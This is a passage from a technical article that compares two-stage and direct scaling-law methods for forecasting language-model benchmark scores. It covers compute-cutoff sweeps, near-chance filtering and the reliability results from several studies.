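Here s is the slope of the curve near the large model's loss, and e is the error that would remain if the forecaster knew the loss exactly. The slope is negative because scores rise as loss falls.

For example, if the slope is −60 points per unit of loss, a predicted loss that is 0.05 too high lowers the forecast by 3 points. If the score curve is also 2 points too low at the correct loss, the forecast is 5 points too low in total, but if the curve is 2 points too high there, the errors partly cancel and the forecast is only 1 point too low.

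When the two errors are independent and average zero, their variances add, so the final forecast is noisier than either step alone would make it. This explains why a two-stage forecast is worse than one made with the correct loss, which is unknown until the large model is trained. It doesn't show that a two-stage forecast is worse than a direct one, because the direct form has its own error.

Some errors cancel completely. If every small run's loss is 0.02 too high, the loss step's prediction is also 0.02 too high. The score step used the same inflated losses, so its curve shifts by 0.02 as well, and the predicted score doesn't change.

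To test the explanation on Apple's data, we would need the error of each step separately, but the published comparison gives only the final error. The fits to the small runs offer some evidence. In Krajewski and colleagues' averages, both two-stage forms fit these runs worse than both direct forms. They nevertheless write that the two-stage forms often fit better, and give an ARC-Challenge fit in which the logistic version beats BNSL. If that were typical, it would suggest a problem that appears only in extrapolation.

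A simpler explanation for the linear version's errors is that its curve has the wrong shape. It fits a plain power law to the score, but scores on two of the five benchmarks clearly don't follow one. The logistic version can bend the right way, so compounding is a more plausible explanation for its errors. Its number of coefficients probably isn't the main problem, since BNSL has more independent coefficients and did much better.

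### The Allen Institute's model ladder

The best evidence for two-stage prediction comes from Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*. They trained a "ladder" of small models to predict the scores of two large ones, one with 7 billion parameters trained on 4 trillion tokens and one with 13 billion parameters trained on 5 trillion tokens.

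The ladder has models with 190 million, 370 million, 760 million and 1.3 billion parameters. The researchers trained each size on 20, 40, 100 and 200 tokens per parameter, for a total of 16 runs. These sizes and token counts imply a lower cutoff of about 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs and an upper cutoff of about 2 × 10²¹. Together, the runs used 5.2 × 10²¹ FLOPs, which is 3.2% of the 7B model's compute and 1.3% of the 13B model's. The largest run in Apple's fit at 20 tokens per parameter used more compute than the whole ladder.

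For the loss step, Bhagia and colleagues fitted the longer law for parameters (N) and tokens (D) to each benchmark separately. Their loss measures how much probability the model assigns the correct answer, per byte of text. For the score step, they fitted a logistic curve to about 1,400 points, because this fit can also include checkpoints saved partway through training. They added an artificial point with zero loss and a perfect score to constrain the curve where the small models provided no data.

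| Benchmark | 7B forecast | 7B measured | 13B forecast | 13B measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 48.4 | 49.0 | 51.3 | 51.6 |
| HellaSwag | 82.5 | 81.3 | 85.3 | 83.2 |
| PIQA | 81.2 | 82.0 | 82.1 | 83.0 |
| Social IQa | 58.7 | 59.9 | 59.9 | 61.6 |
| CommonsenseQA | 75.7 | 72.6 | 77.6 | 74.1 |
| OpenBookQA | 44.2 | 49.4 | 44.9 | 48.6 |
| ARC-Easy | 76.6 | 84.6 | 77.2 | 87.2 |
| ARC-Challenge | 51.5 | 61.9 | 52.7 | 63.8 |

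The forecasts are within about 2 points of the measured scores on MMLU, which tests knowledge in many subjects, and on the next three benchmarks. The average error on the other four is 6.9 points. The forecasts for each large model fail the 10% standard on two of the eight benchmarks.

The ladder's average relative error is 5.9% for the 7B model and 6.1% for the 13B model, slightly below the 6.4% of Apple's logistic version. Its targets have about 80 and 200 times the compute of its largest run, whereas none of Apple's targets exceeds 7 times the cutoff. A two-stage forecast can therefore have a relative error of about 6% when extrapolating much further than Apple tested, at least on these benchmarks.

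### Errors that add up and errors that cancel

Bhagia and colleagues also ran the score step with the large models' measured losses, which isolates that step's error. The next table uses their percentages to split the 7B forecast's error, in points, into its two parts.

| Benchmark | From the loss step | From the score step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | −5.7 | −4.7 | −10.4 |
| ARC-Easy | −4.2 | −3.8 | −8.0 |
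| OpenBookQA | −1.1 | −4.1 | −5.2 |
| Social IQa | −4.0 | +2.8 | −1.2 |

On the two ARC tests, the predicted loss was too high and the score curve was too low, so the errors added up, as Krajewski and colleagues describe. On Social IQa, the predicted loss was 4.3% too high, but the score curve was also too high and offset most of that error, so the good final forecast was partly luck.

The errors cancel even more on Winogrande, where the score step missed by 23.7% when given the correct loss, but the full forecast missed by only 8.9%. Bhagia and colleagues left Winogrande out of their eight benchmarks because the ladder models' scores on it didn't improve steadily with scale.

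The slope of the score step at the target determines whether it amplifies an error in the loss. On Social IQa, the 4.3% error in the loss changed the forecast by 6.7% of the measured score. On ARC-Easy, a 13.3% error in the loss changed it by only 5%, because the curve flattens as scores approach 100%. Amplification was worst with an alternative loss that also counted the wrong answer options. The loss step was off by 4–5% on MMLU and ARC-Challenge, and the final MMLU forecasts were off by 18% and 20%.

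The researchers looked for a way to spot unreliable benchmarks before training the large model. For ten benchmarks, they measured how much the loss jumped between the last ten checkpoints of the largest ladder model. These jumps had a correlation of 0.82 with the score step's error on the 7B model. But one benchmark, Winogrande, has by far the largest value of both quantities. Without it the correlation falls to about 0.33, so checkpoint noise is a weaker warning sign for the other nine.

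### The choice of loss, and skipping it

Krajewski and colleagues compared several losses and other intermediate measures and found that nearly all tracked benchmark scores closely. They concluded that the choice of measure is unlikely to limit a forecast's accuracy. But they judged the measures by their fit to existing models, and the ladder results suggest that the choice matters a good deal in extrapolation.

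Bhagia and colleagues tried replacing the benchmark's own loss with the loss on ordinary web text. The prediction error for the 7B model fell from 16.9% to 1.4% on ARC-Challenge, and from 5.9% to 3.0% on average over the eight benchmarks. For the 13B model, the average fell from 6.1% to 5.4%. They kept the benchmark loss in their main method because it worked better on MMLU, the benchmark they cared about most. A forecaster couldn't have known in advance which loss would work better on each benchmark, so picking the better one afterwards would overstate the method's accuracy.

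They also combined both steps into a single formula with seven coefficients and fitted it directly to the scores. For the 7B model, its predictions were more accurate than the two-step method's on four benchmarks and less accurate on four.

| Method | Average relative error, 7B | Average relative error, 13B | MMLU error, 7B | MMLU error, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps, benchmark loss | 5.9% | 6.1% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
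| Two steps, web-text loss | 3.0% | 5.4% | 2.2% | 5.0% |
| Single formula | 6.8% | 7.1% | 5.6% | 7.1% |

The ladder study and Apple's compare different methods, and neither tests the other's best one, which may explain why their results seem to contradict each other. The ladder's single formula has seven coefficients and is fit to only 16 points, since it can't use the intermediate checkpoints. Apple's direct power law has two coefficients and is fit to many more final runs. Apple's two-stage formulas start from compute alone, while the ladder's start from parameters and tokens.

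The large models also differ in how long they trained. Apple's main targets had about 20 tokens per parameter, like the runs in the fit. The ladder's targets had about 570 and 380, more than any ladder run. Apple's two-coefficient law uses compute alone, so it doesn't apply to such targets. Krajewski and colleagues do offer a direct form for this case:

−log Q = A/N^α + B/D^β

Its MRE was 6.4% on test runs above 6 × 10²¹ FLOPs and test runs with 160 tokens per parameter. This is close to the ladder's error, but the ladder extrapolated further.

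### Smaller ladders

Bhagia and colleagues also tested how the 7B forecast changes when the fit uses less compute. They added the 16 runs to the fit one at a time, from least compute to most. The error on MMLU was about 12% when the runs in the fit totalled 0.1% of the 7B model's compute, and 1.3% with all 16 runs.

This experiment lowers the upper cutoff and leaves the lower cutoff unchanged. The smaller ladder contains no run above about 7 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, so the extrapolation factor rises from about 80 to more than 2,000. It also contains fewer than half of the runs, which is another possible reason for the larger error.

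The error also grew on most other benchmarks, but on the two ARC tests it was slightly smaller with less compute. The ARC forecasts contained two large errors in the same direction, so a change in either could reduce the total error without making the fit more reliable.

The researchers ran two more tests, one limiting the ladder's model sizes and the other its training lengths. Adding larger models reduced the error on most benchmarks, while adding longer runs helped much less. They recommend using a fixed compute budget for larger models before longer training, even though their 7B target trained on almost three times as many tokens per parameter as any run in the ladder.

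### Later alternatives

Researchers have since tried to improve on both approaches. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Scaling Laws*, call the score step's logistic curve sensitive to its starting values and settings. They replace the loss with an estimate of the model's ability, θ, borrowed from the statistics of school examinations. Ability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, and the predicted score is

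Q = average over questions of σ(dⱼ(θ − zⱼ))

Here σ is the logistic function, zⱼ is the difficulty of question j, and dⱼ measures how sharply the question separates weak models from strong ones.

This form still has two stages, and a slope still determines how much an error in θ changes the predicted score. But the question coefficients come from a large set of existing models, so the forecaster doesn't have to extrapolate the score step from a few small runs. Truong and colleagues used 6,612 checkpoints and 37,682 questions. The forecaster then fits only two coefficients for a new family of models, though other developers' models must already have answered the same questions.

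Direct forms have other limits. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites Apple's power law as reliable under controlled conditions, but notes that post-training can change scores substantially without changing pretraining compute. Apple's formula applies only to models that have not been post-trained.

A direct form also needs small models that can answer some of the questions. In *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026), van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve to the GSM8K scores of models trained with up to 10²² FLOPs. Their forecast for a model trained with 10²³ FLOPs was 12 points below its actual score of 25.9%. The extrapolation factor was only 10, but nearly all of the fitted models had scored close to zero.

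## How much compute each formula needed to stay within 10% error

Apple's comparison at 6 × 10²¹ FLOPs favoured the direct formulas, but forecasters with less compute need to know how small the largest fitted run can be before a formula stops forecasting accurately. Krajewski and colleagues tested this in an appendix by repeating the comparison with different cutoffs between fitted and held-out runs.

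### How the sweep works

At each cutoff, the researchers fit the formulas to the runs below it, forecast the scores of the runs above it and calculate the MRE. A formula succeeds at that cutoff if its MRE is below 10%. The cutoffs range from 6 × 10¹⁹ to 5 × 10²² FLOPs.

The "minimum FLOPs threshold" is an upper cutoff on the runs included in the fit. Raising it adds larger runs without removing any small ones, so varying the threshold doesn't test whether a forecaster should drop the smallest runs.

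However, the formulas aren't all fitted to the same small runs. The power-law fit excludes runs that score less than 5 points above chance, while the BNSL fit includes nearly all runs above chance. On a hard benchmark, the power-law fit therefore starts at a higher compute budget than the BNSL fit, even when both have the same upper cutoff. The power law that Krajewski and colleagues fitted to all their runs reaches 5% on GSM8K only at about 3 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, so at the low end of the sweep there are almost no GSM8K scores to fit the power law to. The researchers don't explain how they counted such cases.

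### From passes and failures to a compute figure

A formula may fail at one cutoff, succeed at the next and fail again at the one after. To get a single figure from such a record, Krajewski and colleagues fit a logistic regression, which estimates the probability of success at each cutoff:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(x − x₀)))

In the example below, x is the base-10 logarithm of the upper cutoff. The coefficient k sets how quickly the probability rises, and x₀ is the value of x at which it reaches 50%. The regression finds the values of k and x₀ that make the observed passes and failures most likely. The errors in this table are invented.

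| Upper cutoff (FLOPs) | MRE | Outcome | Fitted probability of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 × 10²⁰ | 31% | Fail | 5% |
| 3.2 × 10²⁰ | 18% | Fail | 14% |
| 1.0 × 10²¹ | 9.6% | Succeed | 35% |
| 3.2 × 10²¹ | 10.4% | Fail | 65% |
| 1.0 × 10²² | 7% | Succeed | 86% |
| 3.2 × 10²² | 4% | Succeed | 95% |

The best fit has k = 2.4 and x₀ = 21.25, so the chance of success reaches 50% at an upper cutoff of about 1.8 × 10²¹ FLOPs. A 90% chance requires a cutoff of about 1.4 × 10²² FLOPs in this example, eight times as high.

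The regression uses only whether each error is above or below 10%, so an error just above 10% counts the same as a much larger one. If the error at 3.2 × 10²¹ were 9.9% instead of 10.4%, every cutoff from 10²¹ up would be a success and every lower one a failure. A sudden jump from failure to success anywhere between 3.2 × 10²⁰ and 10²¹ would then fit the outcomes perfectly. This change of half a percentage point in one error would lower the estimated threshold by a factor of between 2 and 6.

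### The ranking

Krajewski and colleagues found that the direct power law was the most robust formula, with BNSL, the other direct form, close behind. Both kept a low MRE over a wide range of cutoffs. The two-stage linear and logistic forms had higher errors, were more sensitive to the cutoff and needed a much higher cutoff to succeed consistently. On individual benchmarks, the power law's error usually changed more smoothly than BNSL's as the cutoff moved, although BNSL forecast some benchmarks better.

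The text doesn't quantify "much higher", because the four 50% points appear only as lines on a chart. The results at 6 × 10²¹ FLOPs give a rough limit. At that cutoff, the two-stage forms had average MREs of 6.7% and 6.4%, apparently over five benchmarks, with standard deviations of 7.0 and 3.3 percentage points. With those averages and standard deviations, neither form can have exceeded 10% error on more than two of the five. The linear form must have exceeded it on at least one, because five errors between 0 and 10% that average 6.7% cannot have a standard deviation of 7.0 points.

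Both two-stage forms therefore succeeded more than half the time at 6 × 10²¹ FLOPs, so they probably reached 50% success at a lower cutoff. If all four forms reached 50% within the sweep, the two-stage forms needed at most about 100 times as much compute as the direct ones. This assumes that the sweep used the same five benchmarks and that success becomes more likely as the cutoff rises.

In their December 2025 abstract, Krajewski and colleagues reported as a main result that the direct approach extrapolates better than the two-stage approach. The abstract published with the paper in 2026 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, omits this comparison and emphasises forecasts for models with up to 6.7 times the compute. The omission doesn't withdraw the result and may only be a change of emphasis.

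### A higher cutoff brings the target closer

Apple's largest model used 3.77 × 10²² FLOPs, which is about 630 times the lowest cutoff in the sweep but only 6.3 times a cutoff of 6 × 10²¹ FLOPs. A count of Apple's listed runs with about 20 tokens per parameter shows that the rest of the test set also changes as the cutoff rises.

| Upper cutoff (FLOPs) | Compute budgets left to test | Median extrapolation factor | Largest extrapolation factor |
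|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 10¹⁹ | about 32 | about 20 | 630 |
| 6 × 10²⁰ | 20 | 7 | 63 |
| 6 × 10²¹ | 8 | 2.8 | 6.3 |
| 2 × 10²² | 4 | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| 3 × 10²² | 2 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 5 × 10²² | 0 | – | – |

The test a formula must pass therefore depends on the cutoff. At 6 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, its average error must be below 10% on 20 compute budgets, half of them more than 7 times the cutoff, while at 2 × 10²² FLOPs the average covers only four budgets, all less than twice the cutoff.

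The straight-line formula for a forecast's noise lets us separate the effect of a shorter distance to the target from the effect of better data. Suppose the runs start at 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs, with about twelve for each tenfold increase in compute, roughly the spacing of Apple's runs. For the direct power law, we fit the line to log(−log Q). The table gives the standard deviation of the fitted line's value at the target, as a multiple of the noise in one run.

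| Upper cutoff (FLOPs) | Target at 6.3 times the cutoff | Target at 630 times the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| 6 × 10¹⁹ | 0.94 | 2.17 |
| 6 × 10²¹ | 0.43 | 0.74 |

Moving from the lower cutoff to the higher one reduces the noise in the forecast for Apple's largest model from 2.17 to 0.43. The shorter extrapolation accounts for a factor of 2.3, and having more runs over a wider range accounts for a factor of 2.2. Someone who fits runs up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOPs to forecast a model 630 times larger gets only the second benefit. The calculation assumes that the power law is correct and that every run is equally noisy, so it excludes any error from using a curve with the wrong shape, which would also grow with the extrapolation distance.

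This problem affects the compute figures more than the ranking. At any one cutoff, all the formulas predict the same held-out runs at the same distances, so distance alone can't explain why one does better than another. But the compute a formula needs for a 6-fold extrapolation may be far too little for a 600-fold one. The sweep tests extrapolations of 100-fold or more only at cutoffs below about 3.8 × 10²⁰ FLOPs.

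A cleaner experiment would keep the extrapolation factor fixed, for example by testing each fit only on runs with five to seven times the compute of its cutoff. Apple's runs would allow this for cutoffs up to about 6 × 10²¹ FLOPs. Krajewski and colleagues released the losses and benchmark scores, so other researchers could make the comparison without training models.

### Repeated outcomes and empty test sets

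No listed run used more than 3.77 × 10²² FLOPs, so cutoffs above that leave no runs to test. These cutoffs cover about 4% of the sweep's range on a logarithmic scale. Their average error is undefined, and Krajewski and colleagues don't explain whether they left them out of the regression. For cutoffs just below 3.77 × 10²² FLOPs, the test set consists of three runs of the same size, with at most 1.2 times the compute of the cutoff. Almost any smooth curve that fits the smaller runs should stay within 10% error on these three.

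Apple also has no run with 20 tokens per parameter between 1.19 × 10²² and 2.15 × 10²² FLOPs. This gap covers about 9% of the sweep's logarithmic range, and every cutoff in it gives the same fitted and test runs, so the error is the same too. If the researchers tried several cutoffs there, the regression counted one result several times.

Even when the split changes, it usually changes by only one compute budget. The largest models are also in every test set, so if they happened to do unusually well on one benchmark, the forecasts would look too low at every cutoff. An ordinary logistic regression treats each outcome as independent, so it would make the 50% point look more certain than it is. To estimate the uncertainty better, one could resample the training runs, repeat the entire sweep each time, and measure how much the 50% point moves. Krajewski and colleagues acknowledge that they report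 average errors without calibrated prediction intervals, and suggest using resampling to add the intervals.

The paper is also unclear about how the regression treats different benchmarks. The main text describes a separate minimum for each combination of benchmark and formula, while the appendix describes one minimum per formula. Krajewski and colleagues stress elsewhere that reliable extrapolation begins at a different scale for each task, so a single minimum per formula would leave out much of what a forecaster needs to know.

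For some tasks, there may be no compute scale at which a formula stays within 10% error. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) argues that no simple family of formulas can describe every benchmark, because some scores rise steadily, others level off and a few get worse as models grow. It proposes training a neural network to extrapolate the observed scores instead. If a formula has the wrong shape for a task, raising the minimum compute budget may reduce its error only by shortening the extrapolation.

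The minimum also depends on the training data. When Krajewski and colleagues trained models on C4, which is ordinary web text, scores on the code and mathematics benchmarks stayed at chance in runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOPs. A minimum measured on Apple's main mixture, a quarter of which is code and mathematics, would be no use to someone forecasting these scores for models trained on C4.

### Other targets, other verdicts

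The 10% target is a convention, and the sweep's results depend on it. In the invented example, a 20% target would put the threshold between 1.0 × 10²⁰ and 3.2 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, and a 5% target would put it between 1.0 × 10²² and 3.2 × 10²² FLOPs. Changing the target from 20% to 5% would make the same formula, fitted to the same runs, seem to need about 100 times as much compute.

Apple's published errors at the 6 × 10²¹ cutoff show that changing the error target can also change how the formulas rank. The table counts how many of the twelve benchmarks each direct formula forecasts within a given error.

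| Target | Power law | BNSL |
|---|---|---|
| MRE below 5% | 7 | 7 |
| MRE below 10% | 11 | 10 |
| MRE below 20% | 12 | 12 |
| MAE below 1 point | 2 | 5 |
| MAE below 3 points | 11 | 8 |
| MAE below 5 points | 11 | 10 |

With relative error, the power law is ahead only at the 10% target, and only by one benchmark. With absolute error, it leads clearly at a target of 3 points, but BNSL leads at 1 point. BNSL tends to be either very accurate or several points off, so it does better under a strict target and the power law does better under a moderate one. A 5% target would be much harder for the two-stage forms to meet, because their average errors at this cutoff are above 5%, while those of the direct forms on the same five benchmarks are below 3%.

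The fitting method can change a verdict too. Krajewski and colleagues also fitted a version of the power law with an adjustable ceiling:

−log Q = A / C^α + E

The highest possible score is then e^(−E). On GSM8K and LBPP, the best ceiling was 100%, which makes E zero and leaves the original two-coefficient law. But the researchers fitted this version with a different method, which gives less weight to outliers than least squares does. The MRE on GSM8K rose from 9.7% to 11.0%, above the 10% limit, and the MRE on LBPP fell from 13.4% to 6.2%, below it.

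Across all twelve benchmarks, the version with a ceiling had an average MRE of 3.2%, compared with 4.7% for the simple power law and 5.0% for BNSL. On HellaSwag, its estimated ceiling was 91%, and the error fell from 3.7% to 1.0%. Krajewski and colleagues consider some of its ceilings unlikely to be right, including 51% on WebQS, where all the fitted models were far from a perfect score. They didn't include this version in the comparison of all four forms, so it isn't clear whether the extra coefficient would help or hurt at lower cutoffs.

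A forecaster who needs only a general measure of ability can predict an average score across benchmarks. Krajewski and colleagues averaged the scores on ten benchmarks, leaving out GSM8K and LBPP and rescaling the multiple-choice scores so that random guessing scored zero. The power law they fitted to that average had an MRE of 2.1% on the held-out runs. Errors on individual benchmarks partly cancel in an average, so forecasting it within 10% probably takes less compute than forecasting most of the benchmarks separately to the same accuracy.

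### A second test, on vision-language models

Nezhurina, Porian and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets*, also moved an upper cutoff and measured the effect on held-out runs. They compared two ways of training models on images with captions: CLIP, which learns to match each image with its caption, and MaMMUT, which also learns to write captions. They tested how well the models sorted ImageNet-1k photographs into 1,000 categories without extra training for the task.

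Their main formula for the error rate is

Error = A / (C + B)^α + E

The constant B flattens the curve for very small models, which perform little better than chance. E is the error that remains with unlimited compute. They also fitted a version without E, which assumes that a large enough model would classify every photograph correctly. They fitted both versions only to the best run at each level of compute.

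They tried upper cutoffs of 2.5 × 10²⁰ and 5 × 10²⁰ FLOPs. These figures include only the forward pass, so they would be about three times as large under the 6ND rule used for language models. Raising the cutoff moved one held-out run of each model type into the fit, leaving two per type for testing instead of three.

The next table gives the root-mean-square error (the square root of the average squared error) in percentage points of accuracy. The middle column, calculated from the published forecasts, shows the error at the lower cutoff for only the two runs that were also held out at the higher cutoff.

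| Model and formula | Lower cutoff, three runs | Lower cutoff, same two runs | Higher cutoff, two runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, with E | 1.26 | 1.20 | 0.59 |
| MaMMUT, with E | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| CLIP, without E | 1.55 | 1.77 | 1.72 |
| MaMMUT, without E | 1.98 | 2.33 | 2.26 |

For the formula without E, adding a larger run to the fit slightly reduces the forecast errors when they are measured on the same two test runs. The published errors instead rise with the higher cutoff, from 1.55 to 1.72 points for CLIP and from 1.98 to 2.26 for MaMMUT, because the higher cutoff also removes the smallest and easiest-to-predict run from the test set.

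The choice of formula affected the error more than the cutoff did. At the higher cutoff, including E reduced the error by about two thirds for both model types. Doubling the cutoff halved CLIP's error when the formula included E, but it had little effect in the other three cases. The formula without E overestimated accuracy every time, and one more run barely reduced the overestimate.

The formula without E also gave misleadingly narrow uncertainty ranges. For the largest MaMMUT model, it forecast an accuracy of 82.5% from the lower cutoff, with a 95% confidence interval of 82.2% to 82.8%. The model scored 79.4%. With E included, the forecast was 79.7%, with an interval of 78.7% to 80.7%. At both cutoffs, all the measured scores fell outside the intervals from the formula without E. Nezhurina and colleagues calculated these intervals from the uncertainty in the coefficients, so the intervals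 don't account for the possibility that the formula is wrong.

The like-for-like comparison of the two cutoffs uses only four held-out runs, two for each model type, and the cutoffs differ by only a factor of two. It does not show the minimum compute either formula needs to stay within 10% error.

Nezhurina and colleagues then used the main formula to forecast larger models trained on 12.8 billion image-caption samples. They predicted 79.6% for CLIP, which another group had already measured at 79.2%. They predicted 82.0% for MaMMUT, with an interval from 81.5% to 82.6%, but their own model reached only 80.3%. They attribute the shortfall to repeated data, since the model saw each of the training set's 1.4 billion samples about nine times, while the fitted runs had used little repetition. But the CLIP model had repeated its data just as often and still came within half a point of its forecast,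 so repetition may not be the whole explanation.

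## Benchmarks on which small models score near chance

Apple's sweep varied the upper compute cutoff but not the lower one, which also matters when a formula predicts a benchmark score. A model that can only guess gets about the same score whether its training took 10¹⁶ or 10¹⁸ FLOPs, so its score doesn't help show how performance improves with compute. The smallest useful run is the smallest one that scores clearly above chance, and the compute this takes varies more than a hundredfold between benchmarks.

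### Measuring the chance level

Krajewski and colleagues measured the chance level for five multiple-choice benchmarks by training ten models with less than 10¹⁷ FLOPs each and averaging their scores. The averages were 29.2% on ARC-Easy and 21.5% on ARC-Challenge, although random guessing would score about 25% on both, since nearly all their questions have four options. Presumably even a tiny model assigns higher probability to some wordings than others, which raises its score on one test and lowers it on the other. For other benchmarks, they used the standard baseline, which is 50% on Winogrande and zero on tests with free-form answers.

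A wrong chance level distorts −log Q most for models that score near chance. Suppose a model scores 26.5% on ARC-Challenge. Its rescaled score Q is 0.064 if chance is 21.5%, but 0.020 if the forecaster assumes 25%, so −log Q rises from 2.8 to 3.9. The choice hardly matters for a model that scores 60%, because −log Q rises only from 0.71 to 0.76.

### Why low scores disturb the fit

Krajewski and colleagues used their 5-point filter because lower scores varied more and disturbed the fit, partly because the logarithm magnifies errors in low scores. At a rescaled score of 0.03, −log Q is 3.5, and an error of 0.02 in the score changes it to 3.0 or 4.6. At a rescaled score of 0.50, the same error changes −log Q by only about 0.04.

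The straight-line fit uses log(−log Q), which reduces the difference in sensitivity. On that scale, the error of 0.02 moves the low point by 0.16 or 0.27, depending on the error's sign, and the middle point by 0.06, so the low point is still three to five times as sensitive.

The size of the error also depends on the number of questions. If a model has probability p of answering each of n independent questions correctly, the standard error of its score is √(p(1 − p)/n). For a score of 5%, this is 1.7 points on HumanEval, which has 164 problems, and 0.6 points on GSM8K, which has 1,319. Averaging several attempts per problem removes some of this error, but not the part that comes from having few problems.

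Combining the two effects gives the sampling error on the scale of the fit. The table assumes a test with 1,000 questions.

| Score above chance | Error in log(−log Q), free answers | Error in log(−log Q), four options |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 5 points | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| 25 points | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| 50 points | 0.05 | 0.07 |

There is a good case for dropping the lowest scores on a four-option test, because guessing adds noise that taking logarithms then magnifies. A model whose true ability is 1 point above chance would score below chance about a quarter of the time. Its rescaled score would then be negative and have no logarithm.

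On a free-answer test, sampling error shrinks as the score falls, which almost cancels the effect of the logarithms. Sampling error alone therefore doesn't justify a 5-point filter on GSM8K or HumanEval. If low scores on those tests scatter more than the table implies, the cause is probably real differences between runs.

The calculation only roughly estimates the scatter around a scaling curve, because all the models answer the same questions. An unusually hard set lowers every score, which does not look like noise.

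### A different lower cutoff for each benchmark

Excluding low-scoring runs in effect sets a minimum compute budget. The next table shows the compute at which Apple's fitted curves reach 5 points above chance, calculated from the coefficients Krajewski and colleagues obtained with all their runs.

| Benchmark | Compute at 5 points above chance (FLOPs) |
|---|---|
| SciQ, LAMBADA, ARC-Easy, PIQA | below 3 × 10¹⁸, the smallest run in the main fit |
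| HellaSwag | 6 × 10¹⁸ |
| HumanEval | 3 × 10¹⁹ |
| TriviaQA | 4 × 10¹⁹ |
| ARC-Challenge | 5 × 10¹⁹ |
| WebQS | 6 × 10¹⁹ |
| Winogrande | 1 × 10²⁰ |
| GSM8K | 3 × 10²⁰ |
| LBPP | 2 × 10²¹ |

A high cutoff leaves few runs to fit on the harder benchmarks. Apple's main fit covers about 40 runs, all usable on the four easiest benchmarks, but about 16 should clear the filter on GSM8K and only six on LBPP. By the straight-line noise formula, the noise in the forecast for Apple's largest model is 0.43 times that of a single run when the fit uses all 40 runs, about 1.0 times with 16 and about 3 times with six. Krajewski and colleagues lowered the LBPP filter to 2 points to have enough runs, which raises the number from six to about 16.

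These cutoffs apply only to Apple's training data. In Delphi, the model family van Adrichem and colleagues studied, every model trained with less than 10²² FLOPs scored between 0.5% and 2% on GSM8K. Apple's curve reaches 5% with less than a thirtieth of that compute, probably in large part because a tenth of Apple's training tokens were mathematics.

### The filter keeps lucky runs

Filtering on the measured score introduces its own bias. A model that would solve 4% of HumanEval-style problems on average is below the 5% filter, but by luck it will score above 5% about one time in five, with an average score of 6.2% in those cases. The fit includes these lucky runs but leaves out equally weak models that scored lower.

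The runs just above the filter therefore score too high on average. They lie at the low-compute end of the window, so they make the fitted line too flat and the forecast for a large model too low. The bias should be smaller on GSM8K, which has more questions, so chance affects its scores less.

A forecaster can avoid most of this by filtering runs by compute. For HumanEval, the forecaster would find the budget at which the average score passes 5%, about 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs in Apple's case, and keep every run above it regardless of score. One run's luck barely changes that budget, so it has little effect on whether the run enters the fit.

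### Why one study found that only 39% of tasks scale predictably

Apple's paper was partly a reply to a more pessimistic one, *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025). Lourie, Hu and Cho reanalyzed published results on 46 tasks from Gadre and colleagues, who had trained transformers of various sizes on several text collections. They plotted each task's score against the models' validation loss, the loss on text held back from training.

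They counted a task as predictable if its points lay close to a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss, such as taking its exponential. Only 18 of the 46 tasks, or 39%, passed. They sorted the other 28 into five groups:

- inverse, where scores fell as the loss improved
- nonmonotonic, where scores changed direction
- noisy, where there was a trend but the points scattered widely around it
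- trendless
- breakthrough, where an S-shaped curve described the scores better than a line

They give no numerical limit for a close fit, so another researcher might sort some borderline tasks differently.

Lourie, Hu and Cho also found that changes in the setup could alter a trend or reverse a comparison. When they measured loss on ordinary web text, models trained on RedPajama seemed to do better on CoQA, a conversational question-answering test, than models trained on C4 with the same loss. When they measured loss on computer code, the C4 models did better. Changing the validation data reversed the ranking of the two training sets, but not the direction in which scores move with scale. A direct formula avoids this particular problem because it doesn't use a validation loss.

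Lourie, Hu and Cho then compared results on ten of the tasks with those from DataDecide, another public set of small models. CommonsenseQA scores were nonmonotonic in the first set and followed a clean scaling law in the second. The two sets used different architectures and prompts, and models in the first set were given fewer answer options. The researchers excluded another task, SIQA, because one version of the test software had wrong answers marked as correct.

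BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, shows the effect of the fitting window most clearly. It had no visible trend in the DataDecide models, but a trend appeared in the other set. The researchers think this is because the DataDecide models covered too narrow a range of losses. A forecaster with only those models might have wrongly concluded that BoolQ was unpredictable.

Krajewski and colleagues present their power law as evidence against claims of unreliability, but the two studies tested different things.

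| | Krajewski and colleagues | Lourie, Hu and Cho |
|---|---|---|
| Scores predicted from | training compute | validation loss |
| Tasks | 12 | 46 |
| Training data | one main mixture | several text collections |
| Formula | S-shaped on a log scale | straight line after transforming the loss |
| Scores near chance | dropped from the power-law fit | kept |
| Test | error on larger models | shape of the curve through all the points |

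The 46-task study counts a task as a failure if small models guess and larger ones improve. Apple's study could count the same task as a success, because its filter removes the flat part of the curve and its formula can bend to follow the rest. The 39% therefore doesn't measure how often Apple's method would work. Apple's success on twelve well-known benchmarks also doesn't show that its formula would work on most of the 46 tasks, because neither a filter nor an S-shaped curve helps when scores fall with scale or change direction.

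Krajewski and colleagues largely accept this and limit their claims to a fixed data mixture and to compute above each task's threshold. A learned predictor may be more accurate on irregular tasks. The neural network in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* had an average error of 1.99 points on 66 tasks, compared with 3.56 for logistic scaling laws.

### Emergence as an empty fitting window

Researchers first discussed this problem as emergence. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, and concluded that one cannot predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models. For such a task, the lower cutoff is higher than the compute of the forecaster's largest run, so the forecaster has no usable runs.

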